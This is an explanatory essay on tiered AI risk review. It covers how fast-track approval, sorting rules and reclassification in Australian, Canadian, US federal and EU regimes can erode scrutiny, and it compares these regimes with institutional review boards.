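# Fast-track approval in AI risk review and whether scrutiny survives it

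## How tiered AI risk review works

Tiered AI risk review is a way of deciding how closely to examine a proposed use of artificial intelligence before people start to rely on it. An organization defines a few risk tiers in advance, each with its own amount of review. A team that wants to use AI answers questions about its plan, and the answers determine the plan's tier. Low-tier plans get fast-track approval, with little or no individual examination. High-tier plans get a full review, in which people examine each plan and can demand changes or reject it. Governments in Australia, Canada and the United States work broadly this way, as do large companies such as Meta.

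Tiered review saves a lot of time, but it works only if dangerous plans are placed in the high tiers and reviewers still examine plans carefully when most submissions are harmless. Scrutiny can weaken in either respect as the number of plans grows, and organizations will not see this in the statistics they usually keep.

### One chatbot, from questionnaire to incident

Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about housing or disability payments. Someone first fills in the intake questionnaire, whose answers determine the tier, and that person is often close to the project. In Australian federal agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) allows the assessing officer to be either a risk or data specialist or a project officer from the business area that wants the system. An approving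 officer with suitable authority then signs off on the ratings.

Questionnaires convert answers into tiers in different ways. Australian federal officers rate the likelihood and consequence of each kind of risk, and the highest rating applies to the whole use. Canada uses a points system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, its risk score is reduced by 15 percent; otherwise the score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies, from Level I (up to 25 percent) to Level IV (76 percent and above).

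The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance workload place it at Level I, a low level, with no peer review and no notice to the public. The department scored 30 points for risk, about 18 percent of today's maximum, and 29 for safeguards, which did not lower the risk score. Peer review begins only at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

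*NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, from the government of New South Wales, Australia, gives an example nearly identical to the benefits chatbot. Officials there would rate a public chatbot that helps people apply for services as high risk, because the chatbot could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive.

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget numbered M-25-21. Its minimum safeguards apply only to "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on such things as rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions about people's ability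 to apply for critical benefits, though an official can rebut the presumption in writing. A chatbot that recites office opening hours would fall outside the category, while one that tells claimants whether to apply arguably falls inside it. Both could run on the same software, and their classification may depend on one sentence in the project description.

If any risk rating comes out at medium or above, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets federal staff complete a full assessment, drop the project, or change its scope or function until the rating falls to low. Such changes are often desirable, since a chatbot without access to claimants' records is safer than one with it. But a team can also lower the rating by trimming the project's description and leaving the system much as it was.

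If the chatbot is placed in a low tier, approval comes quickly. According to an internal slide described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta's product teams would get an "instant decision" in most cases after completing a questionnaire. Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions and still uses human experts for novel and complex issues. NPR also reported that Meta had considered automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, according to internal documents. Even for low-tier systems, Australian federal agencies require the approving officer to agree that a full assessment is unnecessary.

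A high tier brings much more work. In New South Wales, the chatbot would need a privacy impact assessment, cybersecurity and legal review, and accessibility measures, and it would go before a committee of independent experts and public servants. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* describes the committee's advice as advisory, with agencies keeping full authority over the decision, so only the agency can refuse the chatbot. In the US federal government, the agency must test a high-impact system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which a reviewer who took no part in development must check for gaps. An official then signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing, and pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if that officer certifies them and they meet some further conditions.

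After approval, a use can still be reclassified, or moved to a different tier, which can add or remove duties. This might happen if, six months later, the chatbot's vendor swaps in a new model and the team adds a feature that fills in application forms. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires Australian agencies to re-validate their assessments after a material change in scope, usage or operation, and to review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. It also advises them to watch for changes that vendors make. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire a second time before launch and must update it when functionality or scope changes. In New South Wales, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, systems already in use need no fresh assessment under the state's new framework unless they have changed greatly. All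 of these rules depend on somebody noticing the change and judging that it matters, and the team best placed to notice it would also have to do the extra paperwork.

The chatbot then wrongly tells several hundred people that they do not qualify, and they never apply. They have little reason to suspect the software. If the agency has classed the chatbot as high-impact, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum requires ongoing monitoring, which should catch the error, and a plan to discontinue the system if it performs badly. The memorandum does not require this monitoring for other uses, whereas Australian federal policy requires it for every use within its scope. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that agencies decide in advance which incident patterns trigger independent review, tighter access or suspension. The proposal is sensible,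 but no trial has tested it yet.

### Why organizations build fast tracks

The public list on which US federal agencies record their AI uses grew fivefold in two years, from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a lower figure for 2024, 1,757. These are counts of listed uses, not reviews, and some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting. Government Executive also reports that agencies classed 445 of the 2025 entries as high-impact, which leaves about 88 percent outside the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Meta's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) puts the company's risk and compliance reviews at tens of thousands a year, which is more than the number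 of uses on the federal list.

New South Wales's old AI assessment took more than 40 hours and a lot of specialist input, whatever the proposal's risk, according to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. Its replacement starts with 16 questions that take about 15 minutes, and reserves a deeper toolkit for higher-risk uses. If 1,000 proposals arrived in a year, spending 40 hours on each would take 40,000 hours, roughly the full-time work of twenty people. If a 15-minute questionnaire instead sent one in eight to a 40-hour assessment, the total would drop to 5,250 hours.

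Uniform review delays harmless uses and, more seriously, weakens scrutiny of dangerous ones. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped with the redesign, and its *Building Trust in Government AI* reports that the old framework often involved specialists too early or too frequently, which stretched limited capacity and took effort away from high-value assessments. An expert who spends the morning on a tool for summarizing meetings has less time for the system that flags benefit fraud. Expertise is also scarce in companies. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but practitioners often still lacked the training and organizational support to do it well.

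A team facing 40 hours of forms for a trivial tool also has a strong incentive to avoid review by calling the tool something other than AI, letting a pilot run on, or saying nothing. A use that nobody submits gets no review, which is worse than a quick one. The evidence that teams act on this incentive is thin. The accounts from Digital NSW and CSIRO document delay and overstretched experts, but neither reports staff avoiding the process.

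These points make a good case for proportionate review, which the Office of Management and Budget has made federal policy. The obvious weak point is that 875 of the 1,000 proposals in the arithmetic above get fifteen minutes each, and the saving is safe only if very few of them are dangerous.

### What erosion means

Scrutiny erodes when review finds a smaller share of the serious problems in submitted uses. This share is called the detection rate. If 50 of the uses submitted in a year have serious problems and review finds 40 of them, the detection rate is 80 percent.

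Both sorting and reviewing contribute to it. Let *s* be the share of seriously flawed uses that sorting sends to full review, *r* the share of those that full review catches, and *q* the share of the remainder that the fast track happens to catch. Then:

detection rate = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

With *s* at 0.9, *r* at 0.8 and *q* at zero, the rate is 72 percent. If sorting gets worse and *s* drops to 0.6, the rate falls to 48 percent, even though the full reviewers are as good as before. The rate also falls to 48 percent if sorting stays the same but reviewers are tired or hurried and *r* drops from 0.8 to about 0.53.

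Fast approvals can rise without any of this having happened. The new proposals may be harmless, in which case quick approval is correct, or the review may never have found much, in which case there was no scrutiny to lose. The invented figures below describe three agencies over five years. All three refuse the flawed proposals they find, approve everything else, and take the same average time.

| Agency's situation | Year | Proposals | Serious problems present | Found and refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
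|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct quick approval | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 96% | 80% |
| Correct quick approval | 5 | 4,000 | 50 | 40 | 99% | 80% |
| Erosion | 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 96% | 80% |
| Erosion | 5 | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 99% | 20% |
| Review that never worked | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 96% | 20% |
| Review that never worked | 5 | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 99% | 20% |

A manager sees proposals, refusals and turnaround times, and the three agencies are identical on those measures. They differ in the number of serious problems present, which nobody observes directly. Average approval time is no better a guide than the approval rate, because it falls both when reviewers stop reading and when a larger share of proposals is low-tier, even if each full review takes as long as before.

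To tell the three situations apart, someone has to look for problems independently of the original review. An organization can re-examine a random sample of its approvals. It can also insert submissions with a known flaw, called seeded cases, and count how many the reviewers catch. Incidents are a poorer guide because they arrive late and many harms are never discovered.

CSIRO took a step toward an independent check by testing the new New South Wales sorting logic on more than 2,400 use cases. Twenty were reference cases to confirm that the logic recognized known high, medium and low risks, and CSIRO reports that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. This is useful evidence about *s* when the answers on the form are accurate, but it cannot show how candidly a hurried project team will fill in the form or what happens to *r*.

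### Where scrutiny can be lost

Sorting errors are the most dangerous kind, because a high-risk use wrongly sent down the fast track never reaches a reviewer who could stop it. Small rules about how to handle uncertainty can affect the sorting. Canadian departments that do not know the answer to a question must pick the lowest-scoring option, while Australian federal officers who are unsure of a rating must choose the higher one. Uses can also leave a high tier later. Das and colleagues found that 44 of 272 federal uses in the most closely governed categories in 2024 had left the top tier by 2025, most with no reason given or only a stock sentence.

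When reviewers rely on precedent, one examination can end up covering many systems. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for uses with closely related settings and similar risks. This is sensible when a second office copies the benefits chatbot. But if each new copy is approved because it resembles the previous one, the tenth may have little in common with the only version anyone examined.

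The reviewer's attention can also lapse. Someone who has read a hundred sound proposals in a row may skim the next. Skimming is easier when software has already filled in the form or suggested a rating, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

Even an attentive reviewer may apply a softer standard than before. Suppose the agency let last year's chatbot launch without testing it in Spanish, and nobody complained. The same omission looks reasonable this year, and by next year it seems normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this normalization of deviance, in which departures from a safety standard come to seem normal when no disaster follows.

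Finally, the record can become too sparse for anyone to reconstruct what the reviewer looked at. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9 percent) of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventory. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of those blanks. An agency may have done the assessment and still left the answer blank, but an outsider cannot distinguish a careful approval from compliance theater, in which staff complete the visible steps of a safety process without doing the underlying examination.

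## Sorting AI uses into risk tiers

How many dangerous uses avoid full review depends partly on the rule that turns questionnaire answers into a tier, and partly on the people who answer, who may misread a question or have reasons to want a low-risk tier.

### From answers to a tier

Some questionnaires work as decision trees, in which each answer either settles the tier or leads to another question. *Self-Service or Not* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) presents one for the EU AI Act. The first questions establish whether the Act covers the system. The user then checks a list of prohibited practices, and selecting any of them leads to a rating of unacceptable risk. The next two questions are whether the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, and whether its use appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive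 uses, such as education and hiring. A yes to either makes the system high-risk, unless an Annex III use qualifies for an exemption. The last questions, on features such as chatbots and synthetic images, lead to a limited-risk rating, which a system can hold alongside a high-risk one.

A decision tree is easy to follow and audit, but one mistaken answer can put a dangerous system in the wrong tier. Scoring systems combine many answers, and their designers must decide whether several low scores can offset a high one.

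*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) does not let low scores offset a high one. It scores AI agents, which plan and take actions with some independence, from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how far their actions can be reversed and how sensitive their data is. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier; otherwise, a single 2 puts it in the middle tier. An agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on the other eleven dimensions is therefore in the top tier, even though its average is only about 1.17. ARC also calculates the average, but under these rules it never changes the tier.

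This caution can put harmless uses in the top tier. ARC gives a 3 to anything public-facing, so a public agent that only recites office opening hours would rank with one that pays out benefits. Canada's points total can instead underrate a dangerous use, because one alarming answer makes up only a small part of the score. A rule based on the highest answer should miss fewer dangerous uses than a points total but wrongly flag more harmless ones.

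### The arithmetic of sorting errors

Suppose teams submit 1,000 AI uses in a year and 50 are high-risk. If sorting correctly flags 90 percent of the high-risk uses (45) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950 (95), 140 uses go to full review. The remaining 860 go to the fast track, including five high-risk uses that sorting missed. If sorting flags only 70 percent of the high-risk uses, it misses 15.

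| Uses submitted | Truly high-risk | Share caught | Sent to full review | Sent to fast track | Missed high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 90% | 140 | 860 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70% | 130 | 870 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 90% | 1,400 | 8,600 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 70% | 1,300 | 8,700 | 150 |

Organizations have a hard time noticing when their sorting gets worse. If the share of harmful uses sent to full review drops from 90 to 70 percent, full reviewers get slightly less work, and more than 98 percent of fast-track approvals are still harmless. A manager who checks a few dozen of those approvals will probably find nothing wrong at either rate.

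If an organization sorts ten times as many AI uses and still catches 90 percent of the high-risk ones, its scrutiny has not eroded, but it misses 50 a year instead of five. Those dangerous systems reach the public without a proper examination, so an organization that was comfortable with five misses a year should not assume that 50 are acceptable.

A higher volume of uses can also lower the share of high-risk uses caught. At 40 hours each, 140 full reviews take 5,600 hours, or about three people's working year. The 1,400 reviews in the larger case need 28 people. If the organization does not hire them, the obvious way to save time is to flag fewer harmless uses, which make up 95 of every 140 files in full review. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the share of harmless uses flagged from 10 to 4 percent but also lowers the share of high-risk uses caught from 90 to 70 percent. For every 1,000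 uses, full review now receives 73 instead of 140. The statistics show that the backlog has nearly halved, but not that the number of missed high-risk uses has tripled.

### How consistently people and language models choose a tier

These rates are invented, and research on real classifiers only hints at the true ones. Schnitzer and colleagues tested their decision tree on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified one of their own AI projects while researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone. Several of the observed employees misread the question about prohibited practices. They considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of its intended use, and often reached the wrong tier as a result. The term "safety component" also caused confusion because EU machinery law defines it differently, so an engineer who knows that definition can misclassify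 a system without noticing.

Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about outside safety assessments, which draws on 20 other EU laws. Participants rated access to an expert very highly, but only about 9 percent of those working alone clicked for the contact details, so most people who had trouble did not seek that help. Among the observed participants who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool by themselves. Schnitzer and colleagues studied difficulty and confidence more than accuracy, so their results do not show how many high-risk systems such a decision tree would miss.

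Experts agree on obvious cases and split on others. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts all judged a hiring tool to be high-risk. For a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation alone did not support applying the biometric categorization rule that had decided the tool's rating. Five experts and two systems are too few to establish a rate of agreement. Institutional review boards, the US committees that review research on human participants, also disagree about risk. The gaps in the documents are more telling. Of the 44 facts that the researchers' software looked for, 38 remained unknown for one system and 39 for the other. A project team that fills in an intake form from such documents will have to guess at the missing facts.

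Language models have also been considered for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) used generated scenarios to test a model that could look up passages of the Act. On high-risk scenarios, the model scored 0.85 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It had more trouble telling limited risk from minimal risk, because the Act spells out prohibited and high-risk uses but leaves the boundary between the lower tiers vague. Confusing those two tiers does little harm, since neither brings close review. The high-risk score is more worrying, because the scenarios were written for the test and a hurried team's description of its own project is likely to be vaguer.

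### What a fixed tier leaves out

Even a correct rating covers only one system with one purpose, as it stood when someone filled in the form, but organizations can combine systems. Suppose a benefits office uses one tool to extract figures from claims, a second to spot inconsistencies and a third to order the caseworkers' queue. Each looks clerical, but together they may determine whom the office investigates. Under ARC, a system made of several agents takes the highest tier among them. One dangerous agent therefore raises the tier of the whole system, but a system of three low-tier agents still gets a low tier, regardless of their combined effect.

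The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are stricter about combined systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a component cannot use the Act's exemption from high-risk status if it belongs to a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence decisions about individuals. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes a limited exception for components that are truly separable, do only procedural or preparatory work, and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. The Commission's rule is better than ARC's, but it works only if whoever classifies the component knows what the customer will connect it to.

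A system's purpose can also change. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that, for software that is not part of a regulated product, high-risk status depends on the purpose the provider states in its documentation. But an office can buy an assistant to draft letters and later use it to rank job applicants, without installing anything new. The draft guidelines try to address this through the provider's documentation. Gowling WLG, also a law firm, reports that providers of multi-purpose systems must describe the different uses so that each can be assessed, and that the guidelines limit how far providers can rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions.

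The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 counts a major change in the context, scope or purpose of a federal AI use as a "significant modification". The system's impact assessment must include a plan for reassessment after such changes, but agencies have to write impact assessments only for high-impact AI, so a use that began in a low tier has no such plan. An agency's chief AI officer may revisit a rating at any time, and agencies update their inventories at least once a year. Somebody may therefore still catch the change, though it could take many months.

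For AI agents, a change in permissions can matter more than a change in purpose. An agent that only reads claimants' records scores 1 on ARC's "action authority" dimension. If an administrator lets it edit the records, it scores 2, and if it can execute payments, it scores 3 and moves to the top tier. Its stated purpose could remain "helps caseworkers process claims" throughout, so a questionnaire that covers only purpose would give the same result each time. Liu and colleagues soundly advise reassessing an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, but an administrator can grant a permission in a minute and may not think of it as a new AI use. Their illustrative example shows how the scoring works, but not how many dangerous agents it would identify.

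### When providers judge their own systems

Uses listed in Annex III start out as high-risk under the EU AI Act. As *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, however, the companies that provide and deploy AI systems have to assess risk themselves when they classify them. Article 6(3) gives providers an important power in doing so. A provider can declare that its system is not high-risk, even though the use is on the list, if the system meets any one of four conditions:

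- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption.

Such a rule makes sense because, without it, software that converts job applications into a standard format would carry the same duties as software that rejects applicants. Tools between these two are harder to classify. A tool that highlights each applicant's "relevant experience" could count as preparation for a recruiter's assessment, or it could determine whom the recruiter notices. The company that decides which description fits would also pay for compliance.

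The Commission's draft guidelines interpret the four conditions narrowly. They also reject the common argument that a system should get a low rating because a person makes the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for, and so cannot change its rating. The kind of human involvement may still help a provider show that its system does only procedural or preparatory work. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over interpretation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

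Providers that exempt themselves have to register the system in an EU database, which is one of the few outside checks on these declarations. A November 2025 Commission proposal, reproduced in *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025), would have dropped this duty as a "disproportionate compliance burden" on the grounds that these systems pose no significant risk. That reasoning assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, which the register helps authorities to check.

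The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored the duty to register. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text keeps registration but requires less information, and providers must still document their reasoning before they put a system on the market. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Restoring registration was the right decision, because an authority has to know that a system exists before it can ask the provider for its written assessment.

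The Omnibus also gave companies more time. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, there will be little evidence of how often providers exempt themselves or how often they do so wrongly.

### Ways to land in a lighter category

Companies have a financial reason to seek a low risk rating. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Openly breaking the law is risky, since fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. They catalog conduct between full compliance and open violation, which they call "avoision", that follows the letter of the Act but defeats its intent and saves the company money.

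They sort the methods by how much of the Act a company avoids. The company can argue that the Act does not cover its product, that an exemption applies, or that the product belongs in a category with lighter duties. Memorandum M-25-21 gives US federal agencies similar ways to avoid its requirements.

| What the organization argues | Example under the EU AI Act | Similar opening under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
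| The rules do not cover this product | Add a layer of human advice or ordinary software, then argue that the whole is not an "AI system" | Describe the tool as automation that follows only human-written rules |
| An exemption applies | Present commercial work as scientific research | Keep the system in a pilot of limited scale and duration |
| The product belongs in a lighter category | Market an education product as a general-purpose model | Argue that its output is not a "principal basis" for decisions |

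The first method can leave the danger unchanged. If a person reads the software's advice before acting on it, a company might argue that the product lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of AI requires. But because of automation bias, that person may still act on the software's errors. The Commission's statement about human involvement does not fully rule out this argument, because it concerns whether an AI system is high-risk, while the company claims that its product is not an AI system at all.

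A company can also claim different categories under different rules. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a small vehicle in 2001 to count as a light truck and so face easier environmental rules. Light trucks faced an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats. The AI equivalent might be a developer that picks benchmarks on which its model looks weak to avoid the extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

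The catalog lists possibilities, as its compilers acknowledge. They found little documentation of such conduct under the EU AI Act, which was still new, and relied heavily on precedents from other fields. Courts may reject some of the arguments. Someone would have to compare ratings of the same system over time to find out whether teams that reach a lower tier have changed the system or only its description.

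### Federal uses that left the top tier

The US federal inventories allow a rough comparison of this kind. In 2024, agencies labeled their riskier uses "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or both. In 2025, they chose among "high-impact", "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" and "not high-impact". Das and colleagues traced individual uses from one year to the next to see how agencies relabeled them.

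The 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems, so the researchers had to match entries by title and other details. They first linked entries from the same agency whose titles were identical or nearly identical, which produced 1,162 pairs. For the rest, they calculated a similarity score weighted 72 percent on title, 20 percent on description and 8 percent on bureau name. An algorithm then proposed the best set of one-to-one pairs. The lead researcher checked 186 of these by hand and accepted 170, bringing the total to 1,332 matched uses.

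| Rating in 2024 | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | Not high-impact | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

Another 15 matched uses had a blank or unusual rating in 2024. Most of the riskier uses stayed in the top tier, but 44 left it, while only 13 uses rated "neither" moved up. Uses that agencies had labeled both rights- and safety-impacting were the most stable, with 139 of 153 remaining high-impact. Of the 102 labeled only rights-impacting, 24 left the top tier.

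About 800 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 had no match, possibly because the systems were discontinued or renamed. A team that rewrites its description to reach a lower tier also makes its entry harder to match, so the figure of 44 could be too low. The researchers read public entries and did not observe how agencies made their decisions.

Agencies explained few of the moves. Of the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact", agencies gave no reason for 18, including all of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The inventory rules required a written justification for the middle category but not for "not high-impact", the label that removed the most scrutiny. Agency files may contain some of the reasons, since officials must rebut the presumption of high impact in writing.

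Across the whole 2025 inventory, the middle category held 110 entries, with 109 justifications but only 69 distinct texts. All 32 Department of Justice entries used the same sentence, which restated the definition of high-impact AI and said that the system did not meet it. Similar tools can share a reason, so repeated wording does not prove that the justifications were a formality. But the department moved one of the 32, LexisNexis Accurint, out of the rights-impacting category while describing its outputs identically in both years, and the shared sentence does not explain what had changed about the system.

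Other justifications at least referred to the system. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that one tool's results could serve only as investigative leads, but didn't say how analysts weigh them. Customs and Border Protection noted that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travelers. In several entries, the Department of Energy supported its rating by saying that the system was still in development and that nobody had yet determined its impact, which is a reason to postpone the rating.

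Agencies also rated similar systems differently, even within a single department. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. Within the Justice Department, the Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Veterans Affairs listed two products with the same output, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, and rated only the first as high-impact. Differences between departments are easier to understand, since each designs its own process. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy wrote a checklist for identifying high-impact uses, while the Department of Transportation has a committee that advises on effects on safety and rights.

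### Correction or avoidance?

Some of these changes probably have innocent explanations. M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum between the two inventories, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes the new category as having different criteria, which would properly change how some uses are classified. But as Das and colleagues note, classification under both memoranda depended on whether the AI's output served as a principal basis for decisions, and both covered similar kinds of effects. The new definition therefore explains less than it first seems to. It also cannot explain why two offices in the same department disagreed about PATTERN under the same memorandum.

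The overall share of uses in the top tier is a poor measure of scrutiny. It fell from about 16 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025, but NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425 over the same period, mostly because it began to report research projects, and almost none of these were high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14 percent, so one agency's reporting accounts for a good part of the decline. NASA also told FedScoop that it had flagged three uses as potentially high-impact and cleared them after a thorough assessment. If the assessment was as thorough as NASA says, tiered review worked as it should in these cases.

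Removing a high-impact label is most likely to be an honest correction when the AI is an office assistant. In April 2026 the Department of Energy removed the label from two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report many typical assistant tasks in bulk, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and generating code. An assistant that does only these things probably never belonged in the top tier. The same product would belong there if managers used its output as a principal basis for disciplining staff, and the product's name does not show how it is being used.

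Agencies can misapply the "principal basis" test by mistake or because it suits them. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, told FedScoop that many agencies relied on the test to explain why a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Friedler suggested asking instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer and harder to answer falsely, but it would also flag many more harmless uses. Each would take 40 hours to review if the reviews took as long as those in New South Wales once did.

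Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency that cites human review still has to explain how much the AI's output counts in that decision. Few of the public justifications explain this, so nobody outside the agencies can tell which of the 44 departures are corrections and which are evasions.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The deadline gave them a reason to fix their systems or to relabel them as not high-impact. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and found examples of both.

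The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. If the department stopped using those four, it did what the memorandum requires. The Department of State retired one high-impact pilot, but its two remaining high-impact uses still had no information about how people could appeal.

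The Department of Energy met the deadline partly by reclassification, since the two Copilot uses were its only deployed high-impact entries in that update. It did not respond to FedScoop's questions. The Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. Managing records sounds like ordinary office work, so the new rating may well be right. But both agencies changed their ratings around the date when high-impact uses had to meet the requirements, so an outsider would want to see the reasons.

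Several of the largest departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had not posted an update when FedScoop published its report. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and no independent review had been completed.

Agencies could also have asked for a waiver, which lifts one or more requirements but leaves a use in the high-impact category, though few did. In 2025, 17 of 20 published compliance plans described a process for granting waivers, but none confirmed that the agency had approved one. In April 2026, FedScoop found a waiver in use for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had not undergone independent review. The Department of Energy had rated that tool not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

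The rules make it harder to waive safeguards than to decide that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. The chief AI officer must personally approve each waiver after a written risk assessment, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year. A decision that a use is not high-impact also needs written documentation and a public summary, but a less senior official can make it, and nobody has to renew it. This decision removes every minimum safeguard, while a waiver removes only those it covers.

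## Human-research ethics boards as a long-running tiered system

Tiered review of AI is only a few years old, but review of research on human participants has a much longer record. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had observed men with syphilis at Tuskegee for decades without offering them penicillin. The act required institutions that sought federal health funding for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB). About 2,300 boards operate in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

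### Exempt, expedited and full board

Under the Common Rule, a regulation that about 20 federal agencies share, a study can take one of three routes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for research on the products it regulates.

| Route | Typical study | Who examines it | Later federal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anonymous survey | Depends on the institution | None |
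| Expedited | Saliva samples from volunteers | One experienced board member | Usually none; yearly if the FDA regulates the study |
| Full board | Trial of a new drug | A majority of the board, including a nonscientist, at a meeting | At least once a year |

Expedited review is open only to studies that carry no more than minimal risk and fit a category on a federal list. Parker (2016), in *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight*, explains that the single reviewer has all the board's powers except the power to reject a study. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or refer it to the full board.

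This rule protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer and lets a doubtful one refer the file to a meeting. But approving is quicker than waiting for the next meeting, so a busy reviewer with mild doubts may lean toward approval. Even so, an AI fast track that gives an instant decision has no reviewer who could have doubts.

The regulations define minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely and no worse than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical and psychological examinations, but they set no numerical threshold. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* notes that regulators deliberately left the judgment to each board because they were committed to local control, and that boards apply the standard differently as a result.

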